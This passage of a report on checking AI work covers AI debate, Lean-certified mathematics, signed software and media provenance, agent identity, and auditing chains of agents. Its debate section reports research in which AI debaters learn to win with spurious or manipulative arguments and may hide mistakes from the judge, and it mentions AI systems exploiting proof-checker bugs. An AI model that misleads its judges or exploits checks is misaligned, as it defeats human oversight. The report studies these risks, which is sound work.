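Kenton and colleagues report that when Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems in 2026, the solutions improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Carro and colleagues summarise a theoretical paper from the same year in which Voudouris and colleagues argue that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of varied judges might reduce this risk.

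Manipulative arguments can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to influence how judges interpreted everything after it. Verdicts shifted towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of participants could identify the manipulative side.

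The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so rhetoric chosen at random would probably have less effect. But training would also select for whatever sways the judge.

Their results on speaking order are more worrying. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63% of debates when accusing the culprit and 59% when accusing an innocent person, so whether the accusation was true made little difference. But there were only four stories, and the order never changed within a story, so the first speaker may have had the stronger case in some of them. Irving and colleagues had suggested holding each debate twice with the order reversed, which would show whether the advantage came from speaking first or from having the stronger case.

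### Opposing lawyers

Debate works somewhat like a trial. A lawyer gains by exposing the other side's mistakes, and several have done so by reporting invented citations. The judge doesn't need to be an expert in the subject. But a lawyer has to argue for the client, while Irving and colleagues let an AI debater choose its answer and even agree with its opponent, so neither debater has to defend a falsehood. Many of the experiments, however, did assign a debater a false answer. Two copies of the same model are also evenly matched, while opposing lawyers often aren't.

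The most important difference is that an AI debater receives its reward when the judge decides, and later discoveries don't change it. A lawyer who signed a filing can lose money or a licence if a falsehood comes to light a year later. In the formula for signers, d was the chance that someone would eventually trace an error, but for a debater it is only the chance that the judge recognises the error during the debate. If Alice misleads the judge, she collects the winner's reward, and training makes her more likely to do it again.

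Debate uses rewards and penalties, as accountability binding does, but they depend entirely on the judge's check of correctness, so a poor check creates poor incentives. A developer could withhold part of the reward until the facts are known, but debate is most useful for questions like the manager's, where the facts might take years to emerge. Meanwhile, the person who relied on the verdict is accountable for the result.

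### A judge who makes mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what must be true for a fallible person to check an AI system's claim reliably. The setting is closer to consultancy than to debate, because one system defends one claim. The person asks for details and checks them, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

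The person needs to know in advance how often a false claim can pass a check, however cleverly the AI system answers, and how often people carry out the check wrongly. Given upper limits on both rates, Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that the person accepts a false claim. A true claim has a guaranteed minimum chance of acceptance, which also depends on how reliably the AI system supplies the details.

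Suppose a check exposes a false claim half the time and the person gets 5% of checks wrong, in either direction. A false claim still has a 50% chance of passing each check, so it passes all of five checks about 3% of the time and all of ten about 0.1% of the time. Because of the person's mistakes, a true claim passes all of five checks 77% of the time and all of ten only 60% of the time, even if the AI system answers every question well. More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones, and a tired person will make both kinds of mistake more often.

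The same arithmetic applies to the 1,024-line calculation. A manager who makes a mistake in 2% of steps would complete the ten halvings and the final sum correctly only about 80% of the time.

Splitting the work can still help, because a person may be able to do several small checks reliably but not one large one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking the product of two large tables of numbers. Five quick randomised tests met the targets for both kinds of error, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort did not. The researchers assumed how demanding each task would be and did not test any people.

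Some tasks limit how often a false claim can pass. If a conference schedule breaks at least one of its 200 requirements, checking one at random has at least a 1 in 200 chance of exposing the problem, whatever the AI system says. Debate has no comparable guarantee outside the settings its theorems cover. The chance that the opponent finds the flaw and convinces the judge varies with the models, the word limit and perhaps the speaking order. The manager could estimate that chance by planting errors in old market reports and holding debates about them, but the estimate could be too high, because a system trained to win might hide its mistakes better than whoever planted the errors.

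## Machine-checked proofs and the mathematics released in 2026

An AI system trained to win debates may learn to hide its mistakes from the judge. In mathematics, the judge can be a small program that accepts an argument only if every step follows from the rules of logic, however persuasive it sounds. This is the strongest form of correctness checking, and in 2026 AI companies used it to settle some of the most famous open problems.

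### How a proof assistant works

Asterisk's *automating math* describes a proof assistant as a programming language for mathematical proofs. OpenAI and Anthropic both use one called Lean. Someone translates a theorem and its proof from ordinary mathematical writing into code, a step mathematicians call formalisation. The software then checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

Take the claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on). The formal statement is a line of code that expresses this claim in symbols. A proof could go as follows:

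1. For n = 0 the value is 0, which 6 divides.
2. Moving from n to n + 1 adds 3n(n + 1) to the value.
3. Either n or n + 1 is even, so 6 divides 3n(n + 1).
4. If 6 divides the value for one number, it therefore divides the value for the next, and so for all of them.

Lean expands the steps of a proof into much smaller ones and passes them to its kernel, the small program that decides whether to accept the proof. The rest of Lean, including the tools that search for proofs, can have bugs without letting a false theorem through, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. It applies the same check whether the proof came from a professor or from an AI system that made many failed attempts first.

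A reader should still look for two loopholes. The author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, which Lean accepts with a warning, or add an axiom that assumes what the proof was supposed to show. Lean lists a theorem's axioms on request, so both are easy to find. The ten results OpenAI released in August 2026 contained no "sorry", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

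The kernel can have bugs, and past bugs allowed proofs that 0 = 1, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He wants developers to fix the remaining weaknesses urgently, before an AI system exploits one. But by 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without certificates had failed.

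Aaronson was writing on the day Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had obtained with Anthropic's models. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without sleep would take about 200 days, but nobody has to read it to know that the theorem is true.

### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model. It sorted them into 372 families of related results and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It withdrew three manuscripts a day later because a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*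 (2026).

That left 719 manuscripts. OpenAI had formalised 300 of the main results, equal to about 42% of the number of manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

A reader can rely on the formal statement of each formalised result being true. These results include the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately.

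For the results that haven't been formalized, a reader has to rely on an AI-written manuscript and OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI warns in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." By 10 October, 14 manuscripts had needed repairs, in addition to the three that were withdrawn. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) considers such repairs normal for research at this level.

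The unformalised papers also depend on one another. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other results from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed. In Lean, an unproved result like these would appear as a "sorry", an axiom or an explicit assumption.

A certificate doesn't make the accompanying paper readable. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the manuscript so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". Readers could know from the certificate that the conjecture was true before anyone understood why.

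### The gap between claim and artefact

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) separates three things in any check of AI work. The claim is what the author states in words. The artefact is what the software checks, such as a formal statement, a script or a test. The verdict is what the software reports. Lean's verdict is reliable about the artefact, but it can't show that the artefact expresses the claim.

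They list three kinds of mismatch, all taken from Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*.

- **A changed quantity.** OpenAI proved in 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. One step in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The matching Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is slightly weaker.
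- **A hidden default value.** Suppose a text defines k as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. There is no such number, since every n equals n + 0. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. Lean would then treat k as 0 and accept a proof that (k + 1)² = k² + 2k + 1, and a reader might conclude that k exists.
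- **A changed word.** An AI system asked to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" might write "prime" instead of "odd". Lean would accept a proof, because that statement is true as well.

Only the first of these comes from a published proof. Bastounis and colleagues constructed the other two to show what can go wrong. The first concerns an intermediate step, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the blow-up theorem but deny that it establishes the written argument. Someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up has the answer, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the step with m + 4 derivatives has to check it independently.

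They show the same problem on a much smaller scale with a schoolbook inequality. They gave ChatGPT a true statement about a cubic polynomial, along with a wrong proof that mixed up the polynomial's roots, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right roots, which a student could mistake for confirmation of the original argument. This happens because an AI system that keeps revising until Lean accepts its code will tend to replace a bad argument with a good one.

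A project can also get many statements wrong at once. In spring 2026 researchers at Meta announced that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Their paper reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined that book's translation, couldn't find a single statement without a fatal error. The project checked whether its translations kept the original meaning, but mainly with other AI systems.

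### What no algorithm can always decide

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can catch every such mistake. Their argument extends the example of the missing number k. Suppose a text defines a number as the smallest n for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers. Translating the text faithfully requires determining whether such an n exists. This is easy for x + y = n, but once an equation may have nine or more unknowns besides n, no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

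Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no AI translator can always either give a faithful translation or correctly report that none exists. As Eigner and colleagues put it, no algorithm can always tell when a translation is unfaithful. Even a device that solved the halting problem would not be enough. That problem asks whether a given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can always answer it.

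Because the theorem is only about programs that are always right, it doesn't prevent a program from judging most ordinary statements correctly. A translator can also write a doubtful assumption into the formal statement ("if such an n exists, then ..."), which leaves the question open but makes it visible. Another option is to let the checker report that it can't decide. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) compares a text with its formal version part by part. The whole translation counts as unfaithful if any part definitely mismatches, and as undecidable if none does but at least one is unresolved.

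Eigner and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to keep a person involved. The theorem alone is a poor reason, because people can't solve undecidable problems either. Their better reason is that many sentences have two readings, and only the person responsible for the claim can say which one they meant.

### A procedure for checking the translation

Eigner and colleagues propose roughly the following procedure:

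1. Freeze the claim. The author fixes its exact wording before any software runs, so that nobody can swap in an easier claim later. If the wording has two readings and one could be true while the other is false, both go forward as separate claims.
2. Use independent tools. The AI system writes new code for each tool from the frozen claim. Translating one tool's code for another would copy any misreading.
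3. Read the artefact back into words. A literal description, such as "the code checks the identity for a = 2, b = 3 only", is easy to compare with the claim.
4. Perturb the artefact. Someone changes one assumption or number and runs the check again. If it still passes when the change should have mattered, the check never used that item.
5. Let a responsible person decide. They choose between the readings and settle each mismatch by asking for another attempt, accepting the difference openly, restating the claim or giving up.

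None of the automatic steps is conclusive. An AI system that wrote "prime" where it should have written "odd" might translate "prime" back as "odd", which would hide the error. If a proof passes the check without one of the stated assumptions, the author may never have needed that assumption, in which case the theorem is stronger than they thought. Tools that agree may also have made the same translation error.

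### Two claims and three tools

On 21 October 2026, Eigner and colleagues tried the automatic checking stage on two claims, that 6 divides n³ − n and that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679, so the second claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The procedure split the claim into these two readings.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote code for Lean and for two commercial mathematics packages, Wolfram Language and MATLAB. The three runs took about a minute and a half in total.

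| Claim | Lean | Wolfram Language | MATLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 divides n³ − n | Proved | Proved | Proved, apart from one step |
| The maximum is exactly 0.37 | Refuted | Refuted | Inconclusive |
| The maximum rounds to 0.37 | Proved | Proved | Inconclusive |

The exception in MATLAB's proof was a step that reduced the problem to six cases. The AI system had justified this step in a comment, which MATLAB doesn't check, and translating the code back into words exposed this. An author who meant 0.37 exactly would now have to print 1/e instead, but no tool could determine which reading the author meant.

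The run illustrates the method but doesn't measure its reliability, because two claims are far too few and the AI system had proposed both. Eigner and colleagues didn't carry out the later audit, which includes the perturbation tests. They have no figures for how many mistranslations the procedure would catch or how it would compare with a careful human reader. The same AI system wrote all the code, so it could have misread a claim three times. Eigner and colleagues suggest testing the procedure on claims whose correct verdicts are already known.

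### Who answers for the statement

The kernel determines whether a proof is valid without anyone vouching for it, but someone still has to vouch that the formal statement is the intended one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) includes this human judgment in its definition of faithfulness, which measures how often a formal statement is provably equivalent to versions that competent mathematicians would accept.

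Confirming the statement takes far less work than checking the proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, points out that OpenAI's August release contained 249 pages of manuscripts, but a reader who wanted to check the translation had to read only twelve formal statements. In the October release, a major result towards the Riemann hypothesis has a nine-line statement that uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library. Leech and colleagues say that using this definition leaves little room for rigging. A statement that needed fifty new definitions would take much longer to check, because there could be a mismatch in any of them.

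A mathematician who signed such a statement would be making an unusually good promise, because the task is definite, an expert can do it, and anyone else in the field can read the same nine lines and expose a mistake. Doing this for the 300 formalised results from October would take 300 hours at an hour each, although no single expert knows all the fields involved.

OpenAI published first and left most of this work for later. Leech and colleagues report that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The August release listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI systems had reviewed it. The model that found those ten arguments had also formalised them, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

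After a person approves a statement, it also has to stay unchanged. A Lean user, gasstationmanager (2026), recommends in *Updates* keeping the approved statements in a separate folder and using independent tools to confirm that the AI system's proofs match them. The system can then rewrite its proof any number of times without changing what it has to prove.

### Programs and statistics

Lean can also check that a program meets a formal specification, which takes the place of the theorem. The proof is just as reliable, but the specification is often harder to get right. If it requires only that a sorting program return its items in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require that no items go missing.

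Ordinary language makes this harder. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that people use "positive" to mean either above zero or not below zero. "The red light is on until the blue light comes on" leaves unclear whether the red light then goes off. Hundreds of experts know the standard wording of a famous conjecture. A company, however, may never have written down its rule for shipping charges, and neither a proof nor a software test can supply a missing requirement.

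In statistics even the verdict is weaker, because no proof can establish a claim about the world from a sample. Eigner and colleagues describe, but haven't evaluated, a version of their procedure that runs each analysis separately in Python and R. Fixed rules fill in what the plan leaves out, such as a 5% significance threshold, and the report may describe a claim as "supported" but never "proved". If the two programs agree, the calculation is right for those data and that plan, but the plan may still be wrong.

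Suppose the manager's market report says that rents fell 8%. Python and R might both calculate 8% from a file that covers only new leases, while most tenants' rents rose. The manager would need someone who knows where the data came from to take responsibility for using that file.

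## Signed attestations in software, media and chains of AI agents

Whoever takes responsibility for the rent file also has to be sure that it came from the data supplier and that nobody altered it on the way. A digital signature can establish both almost beyond doubt, for any kind of file, without anyone reading it.

### How a digital signature works

NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the method for US government agencies. If the supplier signs the rent file, the steps are:

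1. The supplier's software puts the file through a hash function, a calculation that reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint called a digest. Changing one rent from $1,400 to $1,300 gives a completely different digest.
2. The supplier has two matching keys, both very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The software computes the signature from the digest and the private key, and the supplier sends it along with the file.
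3. The manager's software computes the digest of the file that arrived, then uses the public key to test whether the signature matches it.

If the test succeeds, the file is unchanged and the signer had the supplier's private key. The manager could show the same evidence to a court if the supplier later denied signing the file. By contrast, the "Signed-off-by" line on a kernel patch is ordinary text that anyone can type.

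The manager must also know that the public key belongs to the supplier. The usual evidence is a certificate, a signed statement in which a company called a certificate authority confirms whose key it is. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to recognise a bank's website.

A file with a valid signature can still list the wrong rents, because signing works equally well on a file full of errors. The supplier may never have looked at the file, since a script can sign thousands of files overnight, much as a person can approve a long list of cases with one click. A thief who has copied the private key can also produce signatures indistinguishable from the supplier's, which is why NIST tells signers to guard the key.

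### What a software attestation contains

People who install a program usually get a finished package and can't easily tell which source code it came from. The xz attacker exploited this by adding a script to the release packages that wasn't in the public repository. Build provenance partly addresses this problem. It is an attestation in which the service that built a package records where the source code came from and how the build ran.

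Three open projects supply the parts needed for signed software attestations. The in-toto framework provides a standard format for attestations. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines what a provenance record must contain and how well the build service must protect it. Sigstore provides the signatures and a public log of them.

A record in SLSA's format has these main fields:

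| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Subject | The package's name and digest |
| Build type | The template that the build followed |
| External parameters | Settings that someone outside the build service could choose, such as the repository and branch |
| Resolved dependencies | The exact version of the source code, and other files the build fetched |
| Builder | The service that ran the build and produced the record |
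| Metadata | An identifier for this run, with start and finish times |

None of these fields records whether the code works or whether anyone reviewed it. An automated build job produces the signature, so there may be no individual who has agreed to answer for the package. OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023), guidance from an industry security foundation, places identifying people and judging their intentions outside the scope of build provenance.

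Developers used to sign packages with keys they kept for years and sometimes lost. With Sigstore, the build job presents a temporary token showing which project it belongs to. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate, the job signs once, and the signing software discards the private key. The signature then goes into a public log that nobody can edit undetected.

This leaves a thief much less to steal, but misuse can go unnoticed if nobody reads the log. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that a project can find signatures an impostor made in its name, but is responsible for looking for them.

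On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a green check mark shows that a package has provenance. Users can click through to the source code, the build instructions and the log entry, according to npm's *Viewing package provenance*. OpenSSF advises registries not to suggest that such a package is automatically trustworthy, but the check mark probably suggests that to most people, even if the page it links to is accurate.

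### Malware with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. According to GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), all of them were released within about six minutes. The malware stole passwords and other credentials from developers' machines. The security firm Unit 42 describes these versions as the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance.

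The attacker published signed packages without forging anything. TanStack's automated build system ran an outside contributor's code with too many privileges, and that code altered stored files that the project's release job later reused. This let the attacker's code run inside the genuine release job and use its temporary identity to sign and publish packages. SLSA (2026) confirms that the resulting attestations named the correct builder, repository and workflow, so a user who checked all of them would have found nothing wrong.

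Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity on the day of the attack, said the packages carried provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA replied that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that a build can't reach the signing credentials or tamper with files that another build will use. SLSA says a Level 3 service would have blocked this attack.

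The SLSA project has an interest in defending its standard, but the attacker did exploit the missing isolation. If a company that specialises in build security could report the wrong level, ordinary users have little chance of knowing what the check mark certifies. Even Level 3 only moves the trust from individual developers to the build platform. It can show that the platform built the package faithfully from the source code, but not that the source code is harmless.

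Several checks on what happened would have been more useful than checking the signature again. Both release jobs failed because a test found a problem, but the packages had already been published. An alert for packages published from failed jobs would have revealed the attack within minutes, according to SLSA. Someone could also have rebuilt the packages from the same source on a separate machine and compared the results, provided the build gives identical output each time. In this case, StepSecurity's AI-based package scanner found the malware, according to Kurmi.

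Few organisations can examine every attestation for every package their software depends on. SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier examine them and publish one signed summary for everyone else. Users would still be relying on a signer, but that signer's job would be to check the attestations.

The attack also put other companies' signatures at risk. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers and took a small number of credentials from code repositories that also held the certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. OpenAI says in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it found no misuse of those certificates but replaced them anyway. It gave Mac users until 12 June to update, because revoking the old certificate at once could have blocked genuine apps too.

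OpenAI had been introducing a rule that delays the installation of newly published packages, but the two computers didn't have it yet. The delay gives other people time to discover malware. It works only if somebody examines new packages during the wait, so it too depends on a check that the user doesn't make.

### What Content Credentials record

Readers of news have a similar problem with pictures, since they can't tell whether an image came from a camera or an AI system. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, news organisations and AI companies, publishes a standard for signed records called Content Credentials. C2PA (2025) describes their parts:

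- Assertions are statements about the file. Every record must include the actions that the signer says took place, such as "created" or "edited".
- A hard binding, also compulsory, normally contains a digest of the file. If anyone changes the image, the record no longer matches it.
- Ingredients are earlier material, such as the original photograph, a clip within a longer video or the prompt someone gave an AI system.
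- The claim connects the assertions to the signer, and the signature protects the whole record from tampering.

The record can also include a trusted timestamp. Software that reads the record checks the signer's certificate against a list of approved certificate authorities. C2PA says that Content Credentials don't indicate whether the recorded history is "true". An approved signer could record a staged photograph as "created", and it would still pass every technical check.

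### A false credential and a missing one

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera in August 2025. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode that let him get a valid signature for a picture the camera had not taken. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

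PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains that Horshack exploited a flaw in the camera's software without breaking the cryptography. The software failed to make sure that the image it was signing had come from the sensor, so the signature protected the false record as well as it would have protected a true one.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates, which also invalidated the credentials on honest photographers' pictures. But the common tools for checking Content Credentials didn't look for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting, so by default they still accepted the pug image. With the setting on, they rejected it. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* adds that affected cameras could keep signing pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon's online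 service.

Removing a credential is much easier than faking one. The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight social platforms. None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them, according to the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube indicated that the video might be artificial.

In a March 2026 audit, the publication Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of it, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Another Indicator audit found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts.

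Some of these failures come from platforms reading different kinds of data. IPTC, which sets standards for photo metadata, notes that Pinterest recognised the credentials on OpenAI's images but not those on Google's, though both companies use C2PA. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some images from Meta's AI tool that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

Suppose a fifth of the images on a platform are AI-generated and the platform never labels a real photograph by mistake. At Instagram's labelling rate, an unlabelled image still has about an 18% chance of being AI-generated, barely below the original 20%. At LinkedIn's rate, the chance is about 8%. A missing label is therefore useful evidence that an image is real only where nearly all AI-generated images are labelled.

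OpenAI acknowledges that a screenshot or a change of file format can remove the metadata, so it now adds SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to its images. The watermark is part of the picture itself, so it should survive screenshots and format changes more often. It helps viewers recognise an image as AI-generated, but a missing watermark doesn't show whether a photograph is real.

### Tying an AI agent to someone who can answer for it

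AI agents now buy things, send emails and run code. If one causes harm, investigators need to know which system acted and on whose authority, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out.

Suppose the manager's agent buys the rent file for $400. If it logs in with the manager's password, the supplier's records show only that the manager bought a file. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead, in which the agent has its own credential naming both the agent and the manager who authorised it. If the purchase were later disputed, the records could then distinguish the manager's actions from the agent's.

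*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three components that such a system needs. Identity binding links an agent's actions to a person or company with legal standing. Certification gives others some assurance about how the agent behaves. An agent ID holds this information for one running copy of an agent. For example, a phone company could tag an agent's internet calls with the identity of the person controlling it, which would make phone scams easier to trace.

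Identity binding doesn't settle who should pay, so a contract or a court has to divide responsibility. Chan and colleagues mention that an employee using an agent, the managers reviewing its actions and the company employing them might all bear some of it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) specifies that an outsider should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action in question. The supplier could check all of this before releasing the file, but could not tell from the credential whether the manager's agent had chosen a suitable file.

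Existing login systems are poorly suited to chains of AI agents. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, assumes that a person is present to give consent and that permission is passed on only once. But an agent may act when nobody is present and hand part of its task to another company's agent. No standard format exists for recording such a chain of delegation, and *AI Identity* reports that this is a serious obstacle to business use. Tomašev and colleagues propose contracts that make each party answer for whatever it passes on. Under those contracts, companies would need a record of the chain to recover their losses.

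Payments are where companies have moved furthest. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists three industry protocols:

- Google's Agent Payments Protocol expresses the user's permission as a signed mandate that includes a digest of the transaction, and returns a receipt. An agent with a mandate to buy the $400 rent file couldn't use it to buy a $4,000 laptop.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, standardises how agents check out.
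- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants authenticate agents.

Researchers have since proposed an addition to Google's protocol that would prevent anyone from using the same mandate twice. *Provable Authority* also proposes checking purchases against the company's own record of who may spend what. If ten agents may each spend $500 but the department has only $2,000, they could overspend the budget even though each purchase was authorised. The proposed system would set aside part of the budget before each agent could pay.

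Amazon's practice of giving each agent its own identity serves the same purpose inside companies. In November 2025 the International AI Safety Report said it was too early to tell whether agent identity systems would be effective or practical at scale. The payment protocols show that companies want these systems, but a fall in fraud or disputed purchases would be stronger evidence that they work.

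### Finding the faulty step in a chain of agents

With good credentials, investigators could identify which agent carried out each step of a job, but not which step introduced a fault. If different companies run the steps, investigators may have only the agents' reports. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested whether an AI auditor could find the faulty step from such reports.

Arslan simulated a supply chain with six steps: certifying raw materials, manufacturing, quality inspection, freight, arrival at a distribution centre and arrival at a shop. One AI agent handled each step, and separate servers limited what each agent could see. In half of the runs, Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document.

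Each agent filed a report. If the agent raised an alarm, its report gave the type of problem, the step where the agent thought the problem had started and a written description. An auditor running on a different model then had to name the true origin. All the agents in a chain used the same model, either GPT-4.1 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, with 57,600 runs for each model.

Arslan had preregistered a different hypothesis, that telling agents they shared responsibility would make them worse at raising alarms, and that this effect would grow as more companies divided the six steps between them. The results didn't support it for either model. The findings about the auditor come from exploratory analysis, so they deserve less confidence than a successful test of a preregistered prediction.

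The table shows how often the main auditor, Qwen3-30B, named the correct step. "Missed" means no agent in the chain had named the true origin, and "named" means at least one had.

| What the auditor read | GPT agents, missed | GPT agents, named | Claude agents, missed | Claude agents, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports | 4.1% | 70.5% | 8.7% | 80.6% |
| Reports without the suspected origin | 45.2% | 55.7% | 35.4% | 71.6% |
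| Raw documents | 60.3% | 76.7% | 69.4% | 69.1% |

An accuracy of 4.1% is far worse than random guessing among the five possible steps, which would be right 20% of the time. When the auditor read the original documents instead of the reports, it found the fault in 60.3% of the same cases. With the reports, it nearly always chose a step that one of the agents had suggested, and the GPT agents' suggestions were often useless. When a document was missing, they blamed the first step 95% of the time, wherever the fault had started.

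To isolate the cause, Arslan deleted from each report only the clause naming the suspected origin. On the GPT chains, the auditor's accuracy rose by 41.2 percentage points where the agents had missed the true origin, but fell by 14.7 points where an agent had named it, because the deletion removed a useful clue. The auditor still did better with the raw documents than with the edited reports, so the misleading clause wasn't the only problem.

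The auditor was also poor at rejecting false accusations. In faultless runs where an agent had raised a false alarm, it named an innocent party 34.4% of the time on GPT chains and 62.6% on Claude chains. It accused nobody in the 7,996 faultless runs where every agent stayed silent. These results came from neutral instructions. When an earlier version of the instructions told the auditor that a fault existed, it reported one in most of the faultless runs where the agents had been silent.

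In GPT chains divided among three companies, agents correctly identified the origin of a fault 13.4% of the time when it lay within their own company and 44.3% of the time when it lay elsewhere. Arslan rejected the idea that agents were protecting their own companies, because accuracy varied with the position of the fault in much the same way when one company owned all six steps.

### When to hide the agents' conclusions

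Suppose the agents miss the true origin in a share w of cases. Using the GPT-chain figures, deleting their conclusions helps on average when

w × 41.2 > (1 − w) × 14.7.

The break-even value is therefore 14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7), or about 26%. If the agents are wrong more often than that, the auditor does better without their conclusions.

The GPT agents missed the true origin in 59.5% of the cases Arslan compared, so hiding their conclusions was clearly worthwhile. It raised the auditor's overall accuracy on GPT chains from 26.0% to 35.5%, but this is only half the gain the formula predicts, so the overall figures must cover a different mix of cases. The Claude agents missed the origin in about 27% of the compared cases, close to the 25% break-even point implied by their results, and hiding their conclusions barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy (63.2% before, 63.5% after).

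The 26% figure shouldn't be applied to other systems. Arslan repeated the test with two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Deleting wrong conclusions again helped both, by 23.1 and 39.0 points on GPT chains, but deleting correct ones hurt them by 30.0 and 17.5 points. The break-even could therefore range from about 31% to 57%, depending on the auditor. In a second simulation, where six vendors' agents built and released software, deletion helped by 47.7 and 61.1 points when the agents were wrong and did no clear harm when they were right.

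Arslan fixed the plans for these repeat tests before collecting the data, so the evidence of harm from wrong conclusions is more credible than the original exploratory result alone. But all the scenarios were synthetic, and real companies' records may contain more clues or more clutter. The main comparison also departed from the registered plan, which called for an auditor to read messages between the agents. The simulation had none, so Arslan used the reports instead.

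Signing the reports would not have helped the auditor. A signature would prove which company's agent had blamed the first step and that nobody had changed the accusation since. That proof might make a wrong accusation look more authoritative. Arslan suggests putting observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a company can withhold the conclusions from the auditor but keep them for other uses. Each agent could sign both fields, and investigators would lose no evidence.

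A company could decide whether to withhold the agents' conclusions from an auditor by planting faults in old orders. If the agents missed the origin of 80 out of 200 faults, their error rate would be 40%. The company should then withhold the conclusions from an auditor whose break-even is 26%, but show them to one whose break-even is 57%. To find an auditor's break-even, the company has to test it on the same orders with and without the conclusions, and test again whenever it changes either model.

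## Medical sign-off for bulk insurance denials and AI prescription renewals

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, software picked out claims and doctors signed the denials without opening the patients' files, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

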